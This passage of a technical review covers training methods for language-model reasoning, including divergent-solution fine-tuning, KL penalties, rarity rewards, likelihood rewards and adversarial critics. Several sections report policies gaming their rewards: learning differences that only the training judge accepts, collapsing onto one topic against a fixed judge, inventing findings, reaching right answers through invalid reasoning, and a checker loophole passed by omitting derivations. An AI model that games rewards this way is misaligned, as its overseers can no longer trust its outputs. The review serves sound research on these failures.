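| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| 100 random problems, three divergent solutions each | 50.9% | 77.4% |
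| 100 selected problems, three random solutions each | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| 100 selected problems, three divergent solutions each | 52.6% | 79.3% |

Training on three random solutions per problem was no better than training on one. The gain in pass@16 came mainly from choosing problems that had at least one unusual solution, and was largest when the training set included those solutions. Across three benchmarks, the best setup beat training on one solution per problem by an average of 2.8 points at pass@16. The largest gain, 5.0 points on AIME 2024, is about one and a half of its 30 problems.

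The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning on older competition problems. After this stage, the model first fine-tuned on divergent solutions reached a pass@16 of 82.1% on the hard MATH500 problems, compared with 79.1% for the model first fine-tuned on single solutions. On AIME 2024, the figures were 36.7% and 32.5%. This fits the idea that SFT determines which routes reinforcement learning can still find.

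It is less clear whether the model used more approaches. On problems it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average divergence between correct solutions was 15.8, compared with 15.2 after training on single solutions. On problems it solved more often, divergence was lower, at 12.6 compared with 13.3 after single-solution training. These differences are small, and Ju and colleagues used the same measure to choose the data. Lee and colleagues found this measure, among others, unreliable for fine differences in approach. The case for the method therefore depends on the additional problems the model solved.

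### Penalties for dropping a solution

A training method can also discourage a policy from abandoning routes it already has. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, usually KL(π ‖ π₀). *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty has the two policies in the wrong order. Suppose the starting policy uses pairing and squaring equally often, and training makes squaring rarer.

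| Remaining share of squaring | KL(π ‖ π₀) | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

The usual penalty, *reverse KL*, averages over the new policy's own solutions, so a route the policy no longer uses adds nothing to it. Here it never exceeds 0.69, even if squaring disappears. Researchers call it *mode-seeking* because a policy can settle on one peak of a distribution and incur only a limited penalty. *Forward KL* averages over the starting policy's solutions and grows without limit as squaring disappears, which makes it *mass-covering*. Training on AIRL's discriminator reward minimizes the reverse KL from the expert, so the penalty for ignoring an expert's second route is limited there too.

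Reverse KL's mode-seeking tendency is weaker than the name suggests, because it does not require a policy to narrow. In Gai and colleagues' formula, which also uses reverse KL, the best policy keeps equally rewarded solutions in their original proportions. However, reverse KL does little to bring back a route that training has lost by accident.

Li and colleagues' method, *DPH-RL*, first samples several solutions to each training problem from the starting policy, then separates the problems that the policy nearly always solves from the harder ones. On the harder problems, training uses only the reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. On the easier ones, it applies a penalty based on either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon penalty is milder because it stays finite when the policy stops using a route.

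In practice, forward KL amounts to SFT on the starting policy's own solutions, with one stored response per problem. Those responses come from the policy's original distribution, so a route it used for a fifth of similar problems should appear in about a fifth of the stored responses. How much SFT narrows the range of solutions therefore depends on how varied its source is, and storing one solution per problem does less harm when the source varies its route from one problem to the next.

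Li and colleagues found that models trained with reverse KL, or with no divergence penalty, could still answer only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO on mathematics and database queries. They also report that forward KL produced several styles of solution where reverse KL produced one, though different styles are not necessarily different approaches. At best, this kind of penalty preserves approaches the starting policy already has, since it gives the model no incentive to find new ones.

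### Larger rewards for rare strategies

Some methods reward variety directly, usually through a measure that takes little compute. Lee and colleagues tested two of them. DQO rewards embedding distance, and DIVER rewards differences in either wording or equations. The table shows the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
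|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO, embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

In the larger model, training with any of the variety rewards left fewer approaches than training with the correctness reward alone. DIVER is the clearest case of a remedy that makes wording more varied but not approach. It preserved the variety it rewarded, but about 81% of the late gain in varied wording came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach.

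A narrower range of approaches can hurt performance. When Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions with the same average quality, the sets that covered more approaches had a higher pass@k and also did better under majority voting.

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards rare strategies. In its method, *Uniqueness-Aware RL*, a larger language model groups all the solutions to a problem by their main idea, ignoring differences in notation or detail. The method then divides each solution's GRPO advantage by f^α, where f is the number of solutions in its group and α is between 0 and 1.

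Suppose six of eight solutions correctly pair the odd numbers, one correctly squares 10, and one is wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.38, so training reinforces pairing six times as much as squaring. With α equal to 1, the advantage of each pairing solution is divided by six to give 0.06, and the six together get the same 0.38 as the one that squares. If all eight solutions are correct, every advantage is already zero, so the division changes nothing. The method can slow the narrowing on problems that the policy sometimes fails, but it has no direct effect on problems that the policy always solves by the same route.

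Hu and colleagues summarize pass@k by its average value as k goes from 1 to 256. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test set | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

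The method beat ordinary GRPO on all four sets, though on Humanity's Last Exam it only restored the performance GRPO had lost. Hu and colleagues also report that the policy covered more of the strategies human annotators had identified, which is better evidence of new approaches than any pass@k score.

Lee and colleagues tried a similar idea, with much less encouraging results. They added to DIVER a reward based on the size of each solution's group, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. After training, GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the training, counted 1.43 approaches per problem from the 3-billion-parameter policy, fewer than the 1.79 under ordinary GRPO. The Qwen judge counted 1.66, although before training it had counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 (2.03 against 2.30). Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to produce differences that only the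 Qwen judge accepted. Two other formulas for the reward had the same problem.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement. Lee and colleagues tested only one policy size, which was smaller and may have had fewer workable approaches. They also added a separate reward for rarity, while Hu and colleagues rescale the advantage, so a common correct solution can never score below a wrong one. If the same independent judge counted the approaches of both sets of policies, the results would show whether the form of the reward matters, or whether Hu and colleagues' policies also learned some differences that only their own judge detected.

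## Rewards that see only the final answer

The methods that reward rare strategies depend on knowing which solutions are correct. Where no verifier exists, another way to protect unusual routes is to base the reward on the final answer alone. The policy can then reason by any route before it writes the answer, and the expert data needs to include only answers.

All routes to a given answer earn the same reward, and in Gai and colleagues' formula equally rewarded solutions keep their original proportions relative to each other. If pairing and squaring both lead to 100, rewarding 100 does not favor either. A route that often ends in a wrong answer becomes less likely, as it should. Training can still narrow the policy to fewer routes through luck in sampling, as it does under any correctness reward, but nothing pushes it toward the expert's route.

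That resolves the problem for the sum of odd numbers, which has one right answer. In the 24 puzzle, the expert recorded 3 × (6 + 4 − 2), so plain answer agreement gives no reward to reasoning that finds 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 instead. The later version of Fanconi and colleagues' method gives it none either, because it labels solutions by the same test. Several newer rewards replace the test with something softer, and they treat the second expression very differently.

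### The probability of the expert's answer

A policy can reach the expert's answer a\* by many routes, so its probability of giving that answer to a question q is a sum over every line of reasoning z that it might write:

π(a\* | q) = Σ π(z | q) π(a\* | q, z), summed over z.

Nobody can sum over every possible line of reasoning, so a practical substitute is to sample some reasoning z and reward it according to π(a\* | q, z), the probability that the policy would write the expert's answer a\* next. The training program cuts the text off after the reasoning, adds the expert's answer and computes its probability, so the policy's own answer doesn't affect the reward.

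In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this probability as the reward and call the method *VeriFree*. Averaged over the policy's reasoning, the reward equals the sum above, which is the chance that a sampled answer matches the expert's. VeriFree therefore has the same expected effect as a reward for exact matches, but with less noise because it doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples. Zhou and colleagues state that this equals a verifier's reward provided that only one string of text can be correct.

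*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the logarithm of the same sum, log π(a\* | q). The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so rewarding reasoning with log π(a\* | q, z) raises a lower bound on log π(a\* | q). *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses log π(a\* | q, z) as a reward.

The bound is exact when the expert's answer is equally probable after all of the policy's reasoning. This is nearly true for the sum of odd numbers, where every sound route leads to 100, but far from true for the puzzle, which has more than one correct expression. Suppose half of the policy's reasoning leads to the expert's expression, which then has a probability of 0.9, and half leads to 3 × 4 + 2 × 6, after which the expert's expression has a probability of 0.001. The logarithm of the summed probability is −0.80, but the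 average logarithm, which is the lower bound, is −3.51. The policy almost always answers correctly, but using the bound lowers its reward by an extra 2.71 nats because its answers are divided between two expressions.

The table compares the GRPO advantages for four samples. The probabilities are invented, but their order is plausible because a policy that has just written 3 × (6 + 4 + 2) needs to change only one sign to produce the expert's answer.

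| Reasoning ends with | Value | Probability of the expert's answer | Advantage, probability | Advantage, log-probability | Advantage, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) | 24 | 0.9 | +1.73 | +1.54 | +1.00 |
| 3 × (6 + 4 + 2) | 36 | 0.02 | −0.55 | −0.01 | −1.00 |
| No expression | none | 0.01 | −0.58 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 | 24 | 0.001 | −0.60 | −1.24 | +1.00 |

The probability reward scores the correct alternative about as low as a failure, but the log-probability reward scores it lower than both failures. This is because the policy now puts nearly all its probability on a different expression.

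Tang and colleagues also have a version that takes the logarithm of the average probability over a group of samples. Each sample's advantage is the logarithm with that sample included minus the logarithm without it. For the four samples in the table, the advantages are +3.11, −0.27, −0.28 and −0.29 before rescaling. The group version removes most of the extra penalty, but the alternative still gets no credit for being correct. In an experiment on the MATH dataset, the group version did better than the single-sample version and, on test problems, about as well as reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers.

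Both methods also train the policy directly to write the expert's answer after its own reasoning. VeriFree weights this part of the update by the answer's probability, while the basic form of Tang and colleagues' method gives it full weight. Zhou and colleagues object that full weight can teach the policy to write an answer that doesn't match its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the right answer is 6, the policy learns to write 6. The objection applies equally to sound reasoning, since a policy that has just worked out 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 would learn to follow it with the expert's 3 × (6 + 4 − 2). In practice, Tang and colleagues use a weight of 0.01 or less on problems with short answers, so the effect there is small.

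### Other wordings and other answers

Zhou and colleagues tested how much it matters that VeriFree recognizes only one form of the answer. They collected other correct forms of the answers to a set of mathematics problems by sampling from a trained model and checking the results, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with and without these forms. They found that the additional forms helped slightly, and they call the restriction a minor limitation.

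That description fits problems where the same answer can be written as 8/5 or 1.6, but it probably understates the difficulty for the 24 puzzle, where different reasoning leads to different expressions as answers. VeriFree's main results also come from favorable conditions, since the training answers had fewer than seven tokens and the main tests were multiple-choice. On one of those tests, MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a learned verifier.

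The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers. Tang and colleagues consider this and find it laborious, since someone has to list the answers first. A program could list them for the puzzle, but that program would already be a verifier.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, try to give credit for other wordings without a list. They score the policy's answer a by how probable the expert's answer is after reasoning of the kind that leads to a:

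R(a) = Σ π(a | q, zⱼ) π(a\* | q, zⱼ) / Σ π(a | q, zⱼ),

with both sums over the reasoning sampled for the problem. If the expert's answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", the same reasoning could end in "No" or in "Quantum physics is not deterministic", so the longer answer should score well. But 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 and the expert's expression come from different reasoning. With one sample of each kind and the probabilities used above, the alternative scores 0.002 and the expert's own expression 0.90.

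The reward can also favor a near miss over other wrong answers. One training question asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, while 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the score may have more to do with the reasoning, because it is easy to be off by one when counting such multiples. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the reward's average over the policy's answers equals the exact-match rate. A policy that never wrote the expert's expression would therefore receive an average reward of zero, however many of its answers were correct.

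A long answer can include the route to the result. In a proof, for example, the steps are part of a\*, so a reward for the probability of a\* favors the expert's argument much as SFT does. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short mathematical answers and on long texts, including proofs. On long texts, the plain probability was so close to zero that the policy learned nothing. The log-probability worked in every setting, but on long texts it only matched SFT, and the policy's reasoning before the answer became very short and stayed that way, so the freedom to reason differently was of little use. Measures to keep the reasoning longer hurt performance.

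Tang and colleagues are more optimistic, since their method beat SFT on a set of proofs. But they measured success there by the probability of the recorded proofs, so a policy that had learned to write equally good but different proofs would have scored badly.

### Why the likelihood reward failed on the 24 puzzle

Cai and colleagues used likelihood rewards as a baseline on their version of the 24 puzzle, with one recorded expression per problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 2.0% of the test puzzles before training and 2.2% after training with this reward. SFT on the same expressions reached 40.7%, and training with a verifier's reward reached 57.7%. They suggest that the base model could not produce good enough reasoning, or informative enough probabilities, for the likelihood reward to work.

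The penalty on other correct expressions is another plausible cause, though they did not test it. Training with the verifier's reward started from the same weak policy and succeeded, so a 2% success rate was enough when any valid expression counted. With 16 samples per group, a policy that succeeds 2% of the time solves the puzzle at least once in 28% of groups. If its successes split equally among four expressions and one of them is the recorded solution, only 8% of groups contain a match.

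The floor on one of the two likelihood rewards may also have contributed. That reward was 0.1 × log π(a\* | q, z), with a minimum of −1. A ten-token expression gets the minimum whenever the geometric mean of its token probabilities is below 37%. If every sample in a group gets the minimum, their advantages are all zero. The floor can't be the whole explanation, because the other reward had none and Cai and colleagues report the better of the two.

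SFT also penalizes alternatives to the single recorded expression, so its result limits how much that expression can explain. On DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with definite answers, the likelihood reward did better than SFT at all three model sizes (49.3% against 42.3% for the largest). This fits the idea that the reward does worse when there are several right answers, but it fits Cai and colleagues' explanation equally well, because the small base model already solved 29.6% of the DeepMath problems.

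### A critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues propose *RARO* (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which compares answers without checking whether they match. One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic reads the question and two unlabeled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about which is the expert's. It can choose either answer or declare a tie, and it never sees the reasoning behind them.

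| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Chooses the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the critic assigns probability p to its favored answer being the expert's. Choosing that answer earns p on average, and a tie earns 0.55 for certain. The critic should therefore declare a tie whenever p is below 0.55. A tie reward below 0.5 would have no effect, because a blind guess would earn more on average.

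Now suppose the critic compares 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) with 3 × 4 + 2 × 6. Both equal 24, so if nothing else reveals which one the expert wrote, p is 0.5 and the critic declares a tie. The policy gets 0.6, the same as it would get for copying the expert's expression. For 3 × (6 + 4 + 2), the critic can find the mistake and choose the other expression, in which case the policy gets 0. The four expressions from the first calculation on the 24 puzzle would then get rewards of 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0.6, the same ranking a verifier gives.

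RARO solved 54.4% of the test puzzles, close to the 57.7% reached with a verifier and far above SFT. When Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among the policy's own answers, judged by the critic, accuracy rose to 75.0%. These comparisons included no expert answers, so the critic must have learned to prefer correct expressions to wrong ones. Its instructions helped, because the prompt for mathematical tasks asks which answer is correct, even though the training reward depends on which one the expert wrote.

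The evidence for the tie option itself is weaker. On DeepMath, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 41.3% with ties and 38.6% without. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the difference is about as large as its own standard error. Each DeepMath problem also has only one right answer, so ties could not have helped by accepting a different one. They probably helped by removing noise, because a critic that has to choose between two identical answers gives the policy a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The same comparison on the 24 puzzle would be more informative.

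Ties can also over-reward wrong answers. About 70% of the critic's verdicts were soon ties, although the trained policy solved only 41% of the test problems. Many of those ties probably gave a wrong answer the same 0.6 reward as a right one.

### When the critic recognizes the author

The fair result for 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 depends on the critic having no other clue to who wrote it. Suppose the expert's expressions contain brackets 80% of the time and the policy's only 40% of the time, and that all of them are correct. When both expressions have brackets, or neither does, the critic declares a tie. When only one has them, that one is the expert's with probability

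(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.86,

and the critic chooses it. An expression with brackets then earns the policy an average of 0.68, and an equally correct one without brackets earns 0.12. Training makes brackets more common until the clue is too weak to beat the tie reward, which happens when about 77% of the policy's expressions have them.

So a tie reward of 0.55 removes the penalty only when the policy's habits are very close to the expert's. A higher tie reward would remove it for larger differences too, but would also reduce the critic's incentive to act on weak evidence of a mistake. In tests on DeepMath, critic tie rewards between 0.52 and 0.60 gave similar accuracy.

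The penalty in this example is milder than the one from text similarity. A correct expression without brackets still earns more than a wrong one, as long as the critic can check the arithmetic. The reward also leaves the policy's reasoning unconstrained. However, the policy's answers become less varied. The 3.3-point gap to the verifier doesn't measure this loss, because a policy could bracket every expression without losing accuracy.

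Recognizable style matters more when the answer is a long text. Cai and colleagues also trained policies to write poems, using about 40,000 published poems as the expert answers. GPT-5 preferred the poems from RARO's largest policy to the originals in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% for SFT and 3.9% for the likelihood reward. This is good evidence that the critic rewards more than resemblance to one recorded poem. But the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues leave open whether this was harmful instability or a sign that several styles are equally good.

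The reward also discourages the critic from choosing answers that are better than the expert's. If the critic correctly picks the policy's poem as the better one, it receives a reward of 0 and becomes less likely to make that choice again.

### A separate judge for each answer

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* presents *Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (RAL), which uses a separate model as the judge. The judge receives the question and a single answer, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability D that the answer came from the expert. The policy's reward is D. The judge is trained on labels that give each answer's source, and because it is separate, it can be much larger than the policy.

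This judge is the discriminator from the earlier sections, applied to final answers instead of whole solutions. Ideally, its D for an answer a is p_E(a) / (p_E(a) + π(a)), where p_E and π are now probabilities of answers. All routes to 100 get the same score. The judge needs no tie option, because an answer that both authors are equally likely to write gets a D of 0.5. But it still penalizes unusual answers. In the example with brackets, D is 0.67 for a correct expression with brackets and 0.25 for a correct one without.

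The researchers tested RAL on three tasks where they could check answers, but they did not use the checks in training. In *Countdown-Code*, the policy must write an arithmetic expression in a Python file, using each given number once to reach a target. The table shows scores on test problems.

| Task | Right answers | SFT | RAL, smallest judge | RAL, larger judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
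| Four-digit multiplication | One | 0.005 | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.949 (4B) | 0.938 |
| Countdown-Code | Often several | 0.449 | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.858 |
| Chemical formula of a molecule | One | 0.945 | 0.773 (8B) | 0.816 (32B) | 0.679 |

On Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored well below the verifier with a judge of its own size, close to it with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and slightly above it with a 32-billion-parameter judge. The margins of error overlap and RAL trained for longer, so it is safer to say that the largest judge matched the verifier than that it beat it. The scores include 0.2 points for a readable file with a wrong expression, so a score of 0.878 means that between 85% and 88% of the expressions were accepted.

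These results show that a policy can become accurate despite a penalty on unusual answers. They are less convincing as evidence that the judge learned from the examples what makes an answer correct. For Countdown-Code, the judge's prompt states that a valid expert solution uses each number exactly once and reaches the target. A large model that can do arithmetic could apply that rule from the start, which may partly explain why larger judges did so much better.

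The judge's accuracy is also a sign that the penalty was in effect. In multiplication, its accuracy at telling the policy from the expert fell toward 50% as the policy improved, but in Countdown-Code it stayed above chance throughout. The researchers suggest that this may partly be because Countdown-Code problems can have several correct answers, so the policy's expressions can be right and still differ from the expert's. They add that more training might bring the judge's accuracy closer to chance, but it would do so by making the policy's choice of expressions more like the expert's.

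The policy's mistakes would also help the judge score above chance. If the policy fails on 15% of problems, a judge that attributed every wrong answer to the policy and every correct one to the expert would be right 57.5% of the time on an equal mix of their answers. Only accuracy above 57.5% would have to come from features of correct expressions. A direct test would compare the judge's scores for different kinds of valid expressions on the same puzzle.

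### Variety with a fixed judge and a trained one

The same formula can also preserve variety if the expert data is varied enough. In another experiment, the policy received one instruction, to write a plausible abstract for a research paper, and the expert data was 5,000 real abstracts from medicine and biomedicine. A single problem therefore had thousands of recorded answers, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

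For comparison, the researchers trained a policy against a fixed judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was given a real abstract and a generated one, was told that the real ones were biomedical, and had to pick the real one. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside the intended field. Their wording and figures differed, so counting shared phrases might not have revealed the collapse.

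With RAL and a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept training, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity, measured by embedding distance, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

The formula suggests that this happens because a fixed judge doesn't track what the policy usually writes, so the hundredth abstract about oysters can score as well as the first, whereas a judge still in training learns from the repetition. If a theme accounts for 1 in 1,000 real abstracts and 98% of the policy's, D for that theme is about 0.001, and almost any other plausible theme gets a higher reward. The same mechanism that penalizes a correct expression for being more common in the policy's answers than in the expert's also penalizes repetition here. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two judges also differed in size, in the kind of reward they gave and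 in whether they were given a real abstract for comparison.

In the last experiment, the policy received the title of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health and wrote an abstract for it, and a 235-billion-parameter model served as the judge. Many good abstracts could fit a title, but each problem again had only one recorded answer, the real abstract. People with biomedical training were shown a pair of abstracts and asked to pick the generated one. They chose the real one by mistake 55% of the time, compared with 44% when the policy had not yet been trained. Five language models made that mistake in only 35% of comparisons, so other models could still recognize the generated abstracts more often than not.

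Abstracts that are hard to recognize as generated can also be wrong. The trained policy's abstracts often justify a hypothesis with preliminary findings, as real ones do. The policy had seen only a title, so it made these findings up, and the judge could not check them.

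## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the reasoning was sound, even when a program can check the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, notes that what counts as an error depends on the designer's goal. If the goal is valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, and this is the best argument for considering the route as well as the answer.

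### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a policy sums 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 19 by first counting the numbers. It computes (19 − 1)/2 = 9 and takes this as the count, but 9 is the number of gaps between the numbers, and there are ten numbers. It then uses the wrong formula for the sum, (n + 1)² instead of n², and gets the correct answer, (9 + 1)² = 100.

The table compares this attempt with three others, first under a reward for the final answer and then under one that also requires valid steps.

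| Reasoning | Answer | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, answer and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, no mistakes | 100 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Wrong count and wrong rule | 100 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Wrong count only | 81 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Wrong rule only | 121 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With the answer-only reward, a policy that corrects just one of its two mistakes gets no reward, so training favors keeping both. The mistakes cancel whatever the last number in the sum is. But if someone asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers, the policy doesn't have to count them, so its wrong rule gives 121 instead of 100.

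If the training set includes questions of that kind, the wrong rule will lose reward on them. The usual defense of answer rewards is that flawed reasoning tends to fail somewhere. This is a good defense, but how well it works depends on how varied the problems are and how easily a wrong method can produce a right answer.

Researchers call a reward for the final answer an *outcome reward* and a reward for individual steps a *process reward*. Uesato and colleagues studied both on mathematics word problems in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of solutions with a correctness label for each step. Later work has used it to train and test step checkers.

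### Invalid proofs behind correct answers

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade more than 5,000 proofs by six language models. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. One part of the corpus covers 112 problems from competitions that normally check only the final answer. For these problems, the researchers kept solutions with the right answer and asked the judges whether each proof was valid.

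Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, so between 30% and 40% of its correct answers had invalid proofs, depending on whether the 59.5% refers to all problems or only those it answered correctly. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

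Not all of these answers were lucky. A proof with a serious gap is invalid even if its main idea is right, and a model can write up sound reasoning badly. The judges also made mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge errs about 5% of the time, based on 90.4% agreement on the proofs that two judges graded. Grading error could therefore explain some of Gemini's 8%, but o3's loss is much too large to be explained this way. The selection may also have raised the rates a little, because models could retry until they got the right answer, which gave them more chances to reach it by luck.

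### Multiple-choice questions

The right answer is much easier to guess on a question with five options than on a competition problem with a numerical answer. Suppose a policy solves a question in 10% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. With five options, 18% of all attempts are lucky guesses, which make up 64% of the correct answers. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, lucky guesses make up less than 1% of the correct answers.

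In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each question from two Llama 3 models. A language model then judged whether the reasoning behind the correct answers was valid. The table shows how often that reasoning was invalid.

| Question set | Options | Invalid, 1-billion-parameter model | Invalid, 8-billion-parameter model |
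|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 5 | 53% | 19% |
| MATH | 4 | 54% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6 | 34% | 10% |

These figures probably understate the problem, since they cover only questions for which at least 6 of the 32 solutions shared the majority answer. The remaining questions are the ones where a correct answer is most likely to be a guess. (The number of options is not the only difference between the sets, as GSM8K is also much easier than MATH.)

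GRPO makes this worse. A correct solution gets its largest advantage when every other solution in the group is wrong, which is also when luck is the likeliest explanation. Schumann and Riezler therefore estimate the probability that the policy does better than guessing on a question, and reduce the advantage of correct answers where that probability is low. They start from a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. For five options and 32 samples, their formulas give these values:

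| Correct solutions | Ordinary advantage | Probability of beating chance | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 95% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.50 | over 99% | 0.50 |

Schumann and Riezler report that their adjustment produced more valid reasoning and more correct answers. But if a policy's usual method fails on a question and a rare method works, the rare method may supply the only correct solution in the group, and the adjustment removes nearly all of its reward. Chen and colleagues do the reverse and give most of the weight to problems with few or no successes. Their approach is safer when answers are hard to guess, while Schumann and Riezler's makes most sense when there are only a few options.

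Their results also support the defense of answer rewards. A separate model trained only on whether answers were right could identify valid reasoning fairly well. For the smaller Llama model on AQuA, its top-ranked solution among those with the correct answer was valid 67% of the time, compared with 47% for a random choice. Outcome labels are noisy, but over many questions they do carry information about the reasoning.

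### Evidence from 2026

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. In one of their examples, a model has to find the area of a circle of radius 2. It uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is correct only because the area and circumference are numerically equal at that radius. Expert annotators found that 17% of responses had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

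That is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers, so the share among correct answers must be higher. To make the test difficult, Wang and colleagues kept only responses on which a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary problems.

The test also measured how well eight checkers detect such derivations. GPT-OSS-120B did best, catching 46% of them, while the specialized answer checker CompassVerifier caught 5%. The 46% partly reflects how the cases were selected, because the test deliberately used ones on which GPT-OSS-120B was inconsistent.

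Sometimes the written reasoning has little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning off at each token and making the model answer immediately. If the answer is just as probable after a few words as after the full text, the rest of the reasoning contributed nothing. They also measured whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

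Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answer rewards on 40 tasks. The reasoning's effect on the answer decreased on 19 of them, and its sufficiency for the second model decreased on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. In a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

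This weakens one argument for answer rewards, which is that they leave the policy free to reason by any route. On easy tasks, that freedom may also let the policy stop doing any useful reasoning. Counting the routes in its written solutions would then show little about how it finds its answers.

### What an expert's route can add

Expert reasoning may teach a policy to reason where answers alone don't. Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of SFT on good worked solutions, before reinforcement learning, substantially raised both of their measures, which then kept rising. Copying an expert does not seem necessary, however, because adding the two measures to the reward also improved them, with no expert solutions and no loss of accuracy. This reward doesn't compare routes, so a correct but unusual solution should receive as much reward as any other if its answer follows from its reasoning.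 But the second model may be unable to follow an unfamiliar argument, and Yu and colleagues did not test such solutions separately.

Expert solutions contain other information that checking the answer can't provide. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the example of fixing a bug. A patch that replaces a whole function may pass every test but be of little use to a programmer who no longer recognizes the code. Human fixes are usually small, so a collection of them shows how much change is acceptable, which the tests do not. Here the difference from the expert's solution is itself a fault, unlike the difference between squaring 10 and pairing the numbers.

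### Checking steps without the expert's route

The simplest way to reward both the answer and the reasoning is to require both to be correct. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the final answer is right and a language model finds the derivation sound, and 0 otherwise. The checker is given the reference answer but no reference solution, so a correct solution by an unusual route should earn the full reward if the checker can follow it.

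The published instructions for checkers help by telling the checker to presume that the process is correct unless it finds a real error, and to accept a different final answer if it can prove that answer correct too. In the 24 puzzle, that would allow 3 × 4 + 2 × 6. But the instructions also treat a missing derivation as correct by default. If training used the same rule, a policy could avoid the check by leaving out its reasoning.

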